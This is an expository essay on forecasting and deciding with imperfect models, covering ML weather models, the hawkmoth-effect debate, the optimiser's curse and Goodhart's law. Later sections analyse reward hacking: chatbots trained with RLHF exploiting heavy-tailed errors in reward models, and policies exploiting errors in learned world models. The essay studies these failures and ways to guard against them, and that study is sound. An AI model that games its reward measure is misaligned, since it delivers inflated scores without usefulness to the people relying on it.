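*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the coarse-graining of the models' training data causes both their accuracy and their lack of a butterfly effect. ERA5 leaves out small eddies and individual clouds, and a network trained on snapshots 24 hours apart gets no data on what happens in between.

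They tested this on a simple system devised by Lorenz, in which 8 large, slow variables interact with 256 small, fast ones. They trained twelve networks of identical design, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Some were trained on only the slow variables and others on all of them, with data taken every one, five or ten steps of the original calculation. The forecasting network with the most complete data behaved most like the real system, including the rapid growth of tiny errors. It also forecast the slow variables worst, with errors about seven times as large as those of the network with the coarsest data. In the network with the coarsest data, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value.

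The networks that predicted the past are further evidence of the same cause. A physics-based model soon fails when run backwards, because friction then magnifies small errors instead of damping them. Yet a network trained on ERA5 at 24-hour steps reconstructed earlier weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. It had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. In the simple system, networks lost this ability when the training data were complete.

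Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked at Pangu-Weather, which comes in four separately trained versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful, with an anomaly correlation above 0.6, for 9.3 days. The one-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, and tiny errors grew much faster, starting at the smallest scales.

Accumulated error may also contribute to this drop, along with finer detail. Each run of the model adds some error, and the one-hour version needs 48 runs to reach day two, while the 24-hour version needs only nine to reach day nine. But in the simple system, networks given only the slow variables kept their slow error growth even at the shortest step, so more frequent steps alone do not seem to produce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that the fast growth in the one-hour version may not be the real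 butterfly effect, since the model generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

If they are right, leaving out detail can improve a model's forecasts. Physics-based models usually improve with a finer grid because, on a coarser one, their designers have to approximate the effects of clouds and eddies with formulas, which are a major source of structural model error. A network can learn the average effect of the small motions on the large ones directly from data. Because it doesn't simulate the small motions, errors in them can't spread and ruin the forecast. This supports the case for coarse-graining from the first section, at least for weather patterns thousands of kilometres wide. An agent with perfect equations and an exact starting state would have no reason to leave anything out, but for an agent with neither, more detail can mean more errors that grow.

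The success of these models is also a reason for caution about claims of impossibility, because people had mistaken a limit on one forecasting method for a limit on forecasting itself. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past records alone, and one estimate put the necessary records at 10³⁰ years. That estimate was for a method that finds a past day closely resembling today and looks at what happened next. Neural networks needed only about 40 years of records because they learn general rules for how weather changes and can apply what happened in one region to another.

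Lorenz's limit may still hold, because slower error growth inside a network does not slow the growth of errors in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the networks lack something essential or have learned a different and equally valid way to forecast, because most of what scientists know about the butterfly effect comes from imperfect physics-based simulations. They suggest training networks on much more detailed global simulations to find out. Directly challenging the two-week limit would require starting states that forecasters could find when they make the forecast, and Vonich and Hakim have no method for finding them.

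### Local weather and record-breaking storms

Even if the limit has moved, that might not help someone who needs a forecast for one valley. The version of GraphCast in these experiments divides the world into boxes about 110 kilometres wide, and Vonich and Hakim apply their findings only to large weather systems. The AIFS has a grid spacing of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for ECMWF's physics-based model. The AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better than that model, but tends to underestimate their strength.

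Machine-learning models are also less reliable for events more extreme than any in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than machine-learning models did. Learning from similar events elsewhere can help, if there have been any, as some of Hassanzadeh's team found in a separate study of Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024. The dam operator's worst losses come from the most severe storms, so a model with a lower average error could still be the wrong one to trust.

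## What happens when the model is slightly wrong?

Better measurements reduce initial-condition error, which is the gap between a system's true present state and the state fed into the model. They don't reduce structural model error, which is an error in the model's equations that no choice of numbers can correct. The dam operator's soil model in the first section had a structural error.

Frigg and colleagues argue that even a tiny structural error can ruin the forecasts of a nonlinear model (one in which effects are not proportional to their causes), whether it forecasts probabilities or single outcomes. Their critics reply that one unusual example and misapplied mathematics cannot support such a broad conclusion.

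### The fish pond

The example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the population as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's population will be 4r(1 − r), the same logistic map that described the insect population earlier. The true rule is the quartic map

(1 − ε)·4r(1 − r) + ε·(16/5)·(r − 2r³ + r⁴), with ε = 0.1.

The two formulas give almost the same results, although they look very different. If the logistic map predicts a population of y, the quartic map predicts y − 0.02y(1 − y). Their predictions after one week therefore differ by at most 0.005, which happens when y is 0.5.

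The forecaster cannot remove this error by replacing the 4 with another number, because the pond behaves as if the number were 3.92 when it is almost empty or almost full, and 4 when it is half full. If the true rule were 3.98r(1 − r), the forecast would also be wrong by up to 0.005 after a week, but the forecaster could find the right number from enough accurate counts. Until then, a wrong number can make the forecasts just as inaccurate. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions was fragile even in chaotic systems with known equations, when the parameters were uncertain.

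Frigg and colleagues present the experiment as a contest between two apprentices of Laplace's demon. Both can calculate anything instantly, but neither can measure the population exactly. The senior apprentice knows the quartic map, while the freshman uses the logistic map. The researchers picked a true starting population at random and chose 1,024 starting values consistent with it. They ran all the values through both maps, divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins, and counted the values in each bin.

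The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly overlapped after eight. The senior apprentice's probabilities still reflected where the true population might be. The freshman gave high probabilities to populations that did not occur and almost no probability to the one that did.

The researchers repeated the test with 2,048 random starting distributions. They measured disagreement by relative entropy, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the freshman's probability for a bin and q is the senior apprentice's. Relative entropy is zero if the forecasts match, and its highest possible value in this experiment was about 10.4. The original pair of forecasts had scored 8.23 at eight weeks. In the repeated test, only about a quarter of the pairs agreed at eight weeks, and almost half scored 7 or more.

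### Why the forecast fails in about eight weeks

Small errors in the estimate of the pond's fish population double each week on average. The freshman's model is wrong by up to 0.005 after the first week. That error then grows just as a miscount of the fish would, and the model adds a new error every week. An error of 0.005 grows to 1, the full width of the range, in about 7.6 doublings.

The horizon formula for chaotic systems gives a similar answer if the error in the equations replaces the error in the starting state. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.1 can rely on the freshman's model for about ln(0.1/0.005)/ln 2 ≈ 4.3 weeks. A perfect count of the starting population does not extend this time. If the pond starts at exactly 0.3, the forecast after one week is 0.840 and the true population is 0.837. The forecast and true population are 0.448 and 0.345 after eight weeks, and 0.166 and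 0.905 after eleven.

An ensemble forecast is supposed to show how its errors grow, but the freshman's ensemble reflects only uncertainty in the count, which also doubles each week. If this uncertainty is initially much smaller than 0.005, the ensemble remains too narrow and can miss the true population. More accurate counts can therefore make the forecast more misleading, because they narrow the ensemble without moving it closer to the truth. With an initial uncertainty of 0.05, the two apprentices' forecasts would largely overlap, although neither would be very useful after about four weeks.

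A slightly wrong starting value can also hide the error in the equations. If the freshman starts the logistic map at 0.299625 instead of 0.3, his forecast stays within 0.003 of the true population for all eleven weeks. He could find this value only by working backwards from the later counts, just as Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find better starting states for GraphCast.

Frigg and colleagues also ran the pond simulation for longer. By week 16, and still more by week 32, the two forecasts looked alike again because both were approaching the pond's long-run statistics. The freshman's forecast was therefore most misleading before week 16, when it was still specific but no longer right. Frigg and colleagues warn that forecasts for other systems may not converge again, because similar equations can have different long-run statistics.

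### Betting on the wrong model

In a second experiment, the freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead, a range at which his forecasts still look good. He sets the odds from his forecast probabilities, so a bin with a chance of one in ten pays ten times the stake. Nine gamblers, who know nothing about the pond that the casino doesn't, arrive with £1,000 each. In every round, the first stakes a tenth of his money on bins with a forecast chance above 1/2. The second does the same for bins between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on bins below 1/256.

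After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money, and the other two were broke. The researchers then repeated the game from 2,048 random starting distributions, giving the casino £1 million each time. In most runs, the casino went bust within a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40.

A casino can lose heavily on outcomes that it wrongly considers rare. If the freshman gives a bin a chance of 1 in 200 and the true chance is 1 in 20, the casino pays out an average of £10 for every pound staked on that bin. Frigg and colleagues found that the casino could survive if it set its odds as though no outcome had a chance below 1 in 5. These odds no longer correspond to probabilities. A later section discusses how an agent should decide without trustworthy probabilities.

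The freshman never checks his old forecasts against what happened. If he had done so before opening, he would have noticed that supposedly rare outcomes were common, and he could have changed his odds. Weather services can make this check because they issue forecasts every day and soon see the results, but nobody can do the same for a forecast of the climate in 2080. Frigg and colleagues' main practical target is UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that included forecasts of the temperature on central London's hottest day in 2080. They stress that their criticism casts no doubt on human-caused climate change.

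### The hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues conclude that structural error limits prediction more seriously than chaos does. The senior apprentice can deal with an uncertain count by forecasting reliable probabilities, but Frigg and colleagues see no comparable remedy for the freshman. Erica Thompson, a member of the same research group, named this problem the hawkmoth effect in 2013, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

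A forecaster who knows roughly how large the structural error is can partly allow for it by widening the ensemble. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, describes research that adds random disturbances to climate models to represent processes that their equations leave out. This turns some of the structural error into uncertainty that probabilities can express. But the forecaster still has to choose the size and form of the disturbances, which is hard for an error that nobody has identified.

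A single fish pond cannot show how common the problem is, so Frigg and colleagues appeal to the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small enough changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. In Lam's formal definition, a map f is structurally stable if, for every map g close enough to f in both values and slopes, there is a continuous relabelling h of the states, with a continuous inverse, such that f = h⁻¹∘g∘h. That is, relabelling a state, applying g and then undoing the relabelling gives the same result as applying f.

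In 1962 Maurício Peixoto proved that most systems on a two-dimensional surface are structurally stable, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can make any of the others stable. But systems on such a surface cannot be chaotic if they change continuously in time. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that in higher dimensions, some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues infer that scientists should assume a nonlinear model is structurally unstable until someone shows otherwise. They acknowledge that their argument from these theorems to bad forecasts is plausible but not rigorous.

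### What the critics say

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, deny that the effect Frigg and colleagues describe exists. They argue that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker condition than chaos. In a chaotic system, almost every small error in the starting state grows, and the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast. A system lacks structural stability if even one kind of arbitrarily small change to its equations alters the overall pattern of its behaviour, and that alteration may barely affect a forecast. The theorems do not give the size of the resulting errors or the time they take to appear. Models of the solar system are not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately.

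The theorems that Frigg and colleagues cite also don't apply to the logistic map. They cover maps that can be run backwards, and the logistic map can't be, because populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

The two pond maps have the same overall pattern, because each folds the range from 0 to 1 once over itself and neither has a stable cycle. For smooth maps of this kind, those two properties guarantee that a suitable relabelling h exists. The freshman's forecasts still fail, because h shifts the starting population slightly and chaos magnifies the shift. The pond is therefore not an example of structural instability, and structural stability is a poor test of whether a chaotic model will predict well.

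The critics also call the pond's true rule a special case. Frigg and colleagues consider two models close if their predictions differ little after one step. Adding any function to the original rule produces a model that passes this test, provided the function is first multiplied by a small enough number. Some models that pass soon become inaccurate, while others stay accurate indefinitely. The critics therefore want evidence that the errors in real models resemble the one in the pond example.

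This objection holds for nonlinear models in general. Suppose the freshman's rule were 2r(1 − r), which is also nonlinear, and the true population were always 0.005 lower than this rule predicts. Unless the pond started almost empty or almost full, the forecast would settle at 0.5 and the pond at 0.495. The gap might widen at first, but it would then shrink to 0.005 and stay there. The objection is weaker for chaotic systems, where an error in the equations acts like a new miscount at every step and its effect grows unless the error has a special form. The pond is typical in this respect, although the eight weeks depend on its particular numbers.

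### Weather forecasts and climate projections

The two sides disagree most about the climate. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy and look for differences that weaken it. Nabergall and colleagues describe one such difference. The freshman predicts the population in a particular week from its present level, while a climate projection concerns long-run averages under different conditions, such as higher greenhouse gas levels, and is not supposed to depend on today's weather.

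Frigg and colleagues reply that slightly wrong equations may also give wrong averages, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-run statistics to use instead. Whether the averages are badly wrong depends on the model and the quantity it predicts, and we cannot determine it from the fish pond example.

Nabergall and colleagues also warn that the hawkmoth argument would undermine much more than detailed local projections. To show that human activity is warming the planet, scientists compare observations with simulations run with and without that activity. If small structural errors made all nonlinear models untrustworthy, these comparisons would be untrustworthy too. Frigg and colleagues think basic physics and observations are enough to establish human-caused warming. The critics answer that observations alone cannot show what the climate would have been like without human influence.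 Defenders of the hawkmoth argument need to explain why it would not apply to global averages, although an unwelcome consequence does not refute it.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to produce probabilities that are useful for decisions. Their argument leaves open how many real models are unstable in a way that matters, and how soon those models' forecasts fail.

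Lam observes that both sides accept that structural error can be a serious problem in some cases, and disagree mainly about how widespread the problem is and what structural stability has to do with it. The pond experiment shows that a model can be almost exactly right over one step and still give confident, badly wrong probabilities a few steps later. The critics have shown that neither nonlinearity nor a lack of structural stability is enough to predict such a failure. Lam thinks a qualitative change can still matter, even if the theorems do not give its size. If a small change in the equations gives a climate model a different long-run pattern, its projections may be useless. But he says it is extremely difficult to work out rigorously how this affects any particular climate model.

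Lam proposes checking whether the particular prediction someone wants to use is stable enough for the purpose. He does not think the model itself has to be structurally stable to be useful, since this requirement might disqualify most climate models. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a prediction is stable enough. In population biology, a model is permanent if all its species stay above some minimum number in the long run. *Coexistence and extinction in flow-kick systems* (2025) reports proofs that, for many models, the standard conditions for permanence also guarantee that permanence survives small changes to the equations. A biologist could then be confident that the fish will not die out, even if she cannot predict how many there will be in a given week.

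### Do several models help?

Forecasters often compare several models, because disagreement between them is a sign that a forecast may be wrong. In October 2012, about a week before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States, the European weather centre's model predicted that the storm would turn west and hit the East Coast, while the main American model predicted that it would head out into the Atlantic. The American forecasts changed over the next few days, and Sandy came ashore in New Jersey on 29 October. The two models had also started from different estimates of the current weather, so their disagreement alone does not show how much of the error came from the equations.

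Someone who trusted the two models equally should have averaged their probabilities rather than their tracks, since averaging the tracks could have produced a path that was unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities gives every outcome at least half its probability under the better model, so a week ahead, landfall would still have been a serious possibility in the combined forecast.

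Averaging several models' predictions can help with quantities such as temperature, where one model's error may partly cancel another's. Suppose the errors of N models each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. Averaging ten models reduces the variance by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 45% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can never reduce the variance by more than half.

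Frigg and colleagues consider a more ambitious version of this idea, in which the forecaster gives every possible model a probability and combines their forecasts. They object that nobody has defined the set of all possible models, and that there is no obvious way to spread probability over it. In practice, forecasters choose from existing models, and perhaps none of these is right. Even an ideal weighting of wrong models would not generally give the same probabilities as the true equations.

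The ozone hole shows how a whole group of models can share an error. In the early 1980s, models of the upper atmosphere predicted that industrial chemicals containing chlorine would slowly thin the ozone layer. Then in 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported, from ground measurements, that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by about a third. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions help chlorine destroy ozone when sunlight returns, and scientists worked out that they were missing only after the hole had been measured. Since all the models lacked them, an average of their forecasts would have missed the hole too.

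## Does searching harder with an imperfect model give better choices?

When an agent uses a wrong model to compare options, the best-looking option may look best because of an error in the model. Comparing more options gives the agent more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to find one that looks good because of a large error. The dam operator in the first section compared four releases, while a superintelligence could compare billions. How much it would gain from the extra comparisons depends on the kind of errors in its model.

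### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an agent who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average zero). This is because the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If three investments are all worth nothing, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty investments, it averages about 2.

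The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because a much better option usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the figure first published. When they are three standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

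Suppose a water company compares many plans for running its reservoirs. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors in the company's estimates follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values, so the estimates have variance 2. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, and multiplying by √2 gives the average highest estimate. Since true values and errors contribute equally to the variance, a plan with a high estimate has, on average, a true value half as large as its estimate.

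| Plans compared | Estimate for the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Searching harder still helps here. The company gains about twice as much from comparing 1,000 plans as from comparing ten, although its disappointment also doubles. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post with the same title as Smith and Winkler's paper, stresses that the agent's expectations are too high but its decisions are not bad. Those expectations can still cause a bad decision if the company uses them to judge whether any change is worthwhile. If switching plans costs 2.5, the best-looking of 100 plans seems to offer a net gain of 1 but on average brings a net loss of 0.7.

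### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If the true values have mean m and variance σ², and the error in an estimate V has variance τ², the corrected estimate for normal distributions is

m + (V − m) · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. In the water company's case, it halves each estimate, which removes the bias exactly but does not recover the value lost by sometimes picking the wrong plan. On average, the plan that looks best out of 100 is still worth 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the plan that is actually best.

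Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of estimates that are all equally uncertain, but it can when some are much rougher than others. Suppose the company has careful estimates for 100 plans, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The plan with the highest estimate has an average true value of 2.2. The company then adds 100 plans that are just as good on average, but whose estimates have an error standard deviation of 3. The plan with the highest estimate is now almost always one of the roughly estimated ones, and its true value averages only 0.8, so the wider search has led to a worse choice. Shrinkage prevents this by multiplying the careful estimates by 0.8 and the rough ones by 0.1.

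But the company has to know how large its errors are. Suppose it believes the error variance is 1 when it is really 3. The highest of 100 estimates then averages 5.0. The company halves this and expects a true value of 2.5 on average, but gets 1.25. It also needs to know how much the true values vary, which it never observes directly. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends the Bayesian method, objected that it isn't obvious which prior assumptions to use.

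### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

They call the curse regressional Goodhart. It requires only that the measure equal the goal plus noise, so it affects every imperfect measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent pushes a measure beyond the range in which it worked. Wind gauges, for example, may give readings that are too low when the wind is faster than they were built for, so their readings no longer predict damage in the same way. Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a system changes the relationship the agent relied on. A company might use past wind speeds to choose a site for its windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart,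 which a later section discusses, occurs when other people respond to the measure for their own purposes.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the system may change sharply outside the range the agent has observed.

### A few very large errors

A wider search can also fail without any change in the system, if a few of the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose one in a hundred of the water company's estimates contains an undetected mistake, such as a wrong unit. These mistakes add errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 100, so every estimate is still unbiased. The chosen plan's true value averages 1.0 with ten plans and 1.1 with 100 plans. With 1,000 plans it averages about 0.03, because the company almost always chooses a plan whose estimate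 contains a mistake. If the company knew that some estimates contained such mistakes, it would prefer a plan with an estimate of 5 to one with an estimate of 150.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about an agent that picks at random from all options with an estimated value above some threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Suppose the errors in the estimates are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that very large errors become rare more slowly than an exponential curve would predict, and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. The expected true value of the agent's choice then falls back to the average for all options, which is no better than choosing at random. If large errors instead become rare faster than any exponential curve, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

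Both theorems assume that an option's error is independent of its true value, but Kwa and colleagues think this is probably false of real errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish cases in which optimising the measure too far is useless from cases in which it damages the goal.

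A result about the limit may be of little use for judging a search that anyone could carry out. The water company's errors are normally distributed, so they are technically light-tailed and the optimistic theorem applies. But the company would have to compare more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ plans before its choice was again worth 1 on average.

### Options that the data barely cover

Large errors are most likely where an agent has little data, and an optimiser may choose exactly the options where they occur. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be framed as choosing a drug dose. The benefit rises linearly to 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. Researchers test doses spread evenly over the full range and fit a straight line through zero. With unlimited data, the line is off by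 at most 1.5 points up to the 99% dose. Its highest prediction is 99.5 points at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero.

An agent that uses this line to compare ten randomly chosen doses will pick the largest and get 87 points on average. It gets 63 points if it compares 100 doses and 10 points if it compares 1,000, even though the predicted benefit rises from 90 to 99.

A more flexible model could fit the drop, but flexible models need some restraint to stop them from fitting noise, and that restraint can also mislead an optimiser. Bastani and colleagues describe a resettlement agency that has sent almost all refugees to city B and hardly any to city A. A trait such as language skill raises a refugee's chance of work equally in both cities, but the agency can't tell from its records whether the skill matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a common statistical method,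 divides the effect between these two explanations, so its predictions for B are right but it estimates that the skill matters half as much in A. An optimiser using these estimates sends refugees with below-average skill to A, where their lack of skill seems to matter less, but the predicted gain does not exist.

Bastani and colleagues tested how large such imaginary gains can be. Researchers had proposed assigning refugees to American cities using predictions of each person's chance of finding work in each city. Published estimates of the resulting gain in employment ranged from 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built a simulated dataset that closely resembled the real one, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. They trained prediction models on it, optimised the assignments, and used the models to estimate the benefit. The estimated gains were around 60%, although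 the true gain was zero.

The models passed the usual tests, predicting employment accurately for people outside the training data and giving similar results when retrained. Many researchers would have trusted them. In a sample of 55 papers that optimised decisions using a model fitted to data, 53 also used a model to estimate the benefit, and 35 of those used the same model for both.

The real assignment algorithms may still be useful; the simulation shows only that this way of evaluating them can't establish whether they are. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the research teams began checking its algorithm without relying on a model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

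### Planning inside a learned simulator

Many AI systems that control robots or play games learn a simulator of their surroundings, called a world model, and use it to test policies. *RENEW* (2026) describes the main danger, model exploitation, in which a policy scores highly in simulation but not in reality because it relies on moves whose results the simulator gets wrong. The starting states that Vonich and Hakim fitted to GraphCast are a related case, since most of their benefit disappeared in a second weather model.

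*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this danger is hard to rule out. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and agents that can vary the probability of each action continuously. Any simulator that does not rank all policies correctly must reverse the true order of some pair, unless the simulator or reality gives every policy the same value. Reversals occur even among policies close to the best. But they may be very small, and the proof does not show that an optimiser will pick the worse policy of the pair.

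The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious reversal. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event one step ahead. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can tolerate a reversal of up to ε in total reward. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. A horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is always safe. The exact formula for the longest safe horizon is

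H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, this gives 11 steps if δ is 1%, and 101 steps if δ is 0.01%. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon about ninefold, a much larger gain than in chaotic systems, where the horizon grows only logarithmically with accuracy. But δ is a strict measure of accuracy. If the possible states are finely divided, a deterministic model that is always slightly off, like the freshman's model of the fish pond, assigns zero probability to the state that actually follows. Then δ is 1, and the guarantee covers only two steps.

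These are worst-case guarantees, and a real optimiser may do much better. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a controller that had to swing up a simulated jointed pendulum. It was trained three times, with ten test episodes each time. The rewards its world model predicted were close to those it received. The researchers suggest this is because the controller plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step, as the dam operator does when recalculating releases. They warn that the learned model may be less accurate for other tasks.

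### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent can guard against exploitation by lowering each estimate according to how uncertain it is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method called MOReL, which changes the simulator so that any move with a highly uncertain result leads to a dead end. A policy that relies on such moves scores badly. Other methods optimise for the worst case among plausible models, an approach the next section examines.

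To apply a penalty, the agent has to recognise which estimates are uncertain. It can train several models and see where they disagree, which *Dream-MPC* suggests as a further protection. This method fails when all the models make the same mistake, as the ozone models did. In the drug example, every straight line fitted to enough data predicts nearly the same benefit at the maximum dose, so an agent that measured uncertainty by disagreement would find almost none there.

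### Staying near the data

Another approach is to restrict the agent to actions similar to those in its data. Developers of chatbots often do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. To limit exploitation of the reward model's errors, they subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the new chatbot's answers and the original's, the same measure Frigg and colleagues used to compare forecasts of the fish pond. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall when a chatbot moved too far from the original.

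Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original chatbot gives an answer with a reward of at least r with probability r⁻³, so that one answer in a billion has a reward of 1,000 or more. Training the chatbot to give such answers 1% of the time adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a relative entropy of only about 0.15. Training it to give answers with a reward of a million once in 100,000 times adds as much, with a relative entropy of about 0.0003. In this way, the average reward can be made as high as anyone likes while the chatbot hardly differs from the original. If only the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, almost all the extra reward comes from errors, and the answers are no more useful than before. This result does not require errors and true values to be independent.

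With light tails, the penalty works better. If high rewards had probability e⁻ʳ instead, adding 10 to the average in this way would require a relative entropy of about 10, however large the individual rewards. Kwa and colleagues examined one small and one medium-sized reward model and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used an optimiser to search for text that one of the models overrated. A chatbot that gave the best text from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, for a relative entropy of about 13. They caution that later reward models may have heavier tails and suggest capping the reward as protection.

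Staying near the data also rules out any good option that nobody has tried. A superintelligence under this restriction could improve on human practice only by making choices that people already make fairly often, or by combining them better.

### Fresh measurements

An agent can test an option before relying on it. In the water company's original example, measuring 1,000 plans twice each and averaging the results leads to a chosen plan worth 2.6 on average. Using the same 2,000 measurements to measure 2,000 plans once each leads to one worth only 2.4.

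The second measurement must not share the first one's errors. Bastani and colleagues show that choosing with a model fitted to half the records and checking the choice with a model fitted to the other half can fail, because both halves come from the same records. If almost no refugees have gone to city A, both models will make the same mistake about it. A safer check uses only refugees whom the agency sent where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each person by how unlikely that assignment was. This gives an unbiased estimate if past assignments were random with known probabilities. But when there are many cities, few past assignments match the algorithm's choices, so the estimate can be very imprecise.

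Trying the chosen option in reality gives the agent data to check the model's estimate of that option. If the estimate was too high, the agent finds out and can correct the model. If an option's estimate is too low, the agent may never try it, so some learning methods have the agent deliberately try actions whose results are uncertain. This does little harm in a game, but a dam operator who tests an uncertain release during a severe storm may flood a town.

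## How should an agent decide when none of its models is right?

Most of the corrections in the previous section require the agent to know something about its own errors. In Bayesian decision theory, this knowledge comes from a prior, the probabilities the agent holds before it sees the data. The agent then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its modern form in 1954, but he did not think it applied to every decision.

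### Small worlds and large worlds

Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a "small world". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world, such as roulette, an agent can always look before it leaps. It can list every outcome and every piece of news that might matter, and work out in advance how it would respond. In a large world, such as science, it must cross some bridges when it comes to them. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

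Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with each other. An agent that satisfies them behaves as if it had probabilities and maximised expected utility, but the probabilities may be badly wrong. Binmore's example is a roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently on that feeling.

Savage valued consistency because it gives an agent a way to test its gut feelings. The agent imagines each piece of evidence it might receive, asks what it would then believe, and revises its opinions until all the answers fit together. In a large world the agent can't finish this exercise, so its prior lacks the support this test would provide. A superintelligence could examine far more cases than a person, so it could finish the exercise for more of the world. But Binmore argues that extra computing power does not remove the problem, because large worlds always contain implications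 that nobody has explored.

### What Bayesian guarantees assume

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If it holds, Bayes' rule limits how much worse the agent's forecasts can be than those of someone who knew the true hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of w, and we score each forecast by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The agent's combined forecast gives any sequence of events at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The agent's total score can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the truth by at most ln(1/w), however many forecasts it makes. If w is one in a million, this limit is about 13.8 points.

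If the truth is not on the list, w is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. By the same argument, the agent will still forecast nearly as well as its best hypothesis. But that hypothesis may be poor, and even if it forecasts best, it may not lead the agent to the best action. This result also covers only the data the agent sees, which depend on its actions.

### Learning the least bad hypothesis

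Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe what happens to a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false. Let K be the relative entropy between the truth and a hypothesis, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If the agent starts with even odds on two hypotheses, its probability for the first after t observations is roughly

1 / (1 + exp(−t(K₂ − K₁))).

If the first hypothesis is closer to the truth by only 0.01, the agent will be about 99.995% sure of it after 1,000 observations, even though the hypothesis is false.

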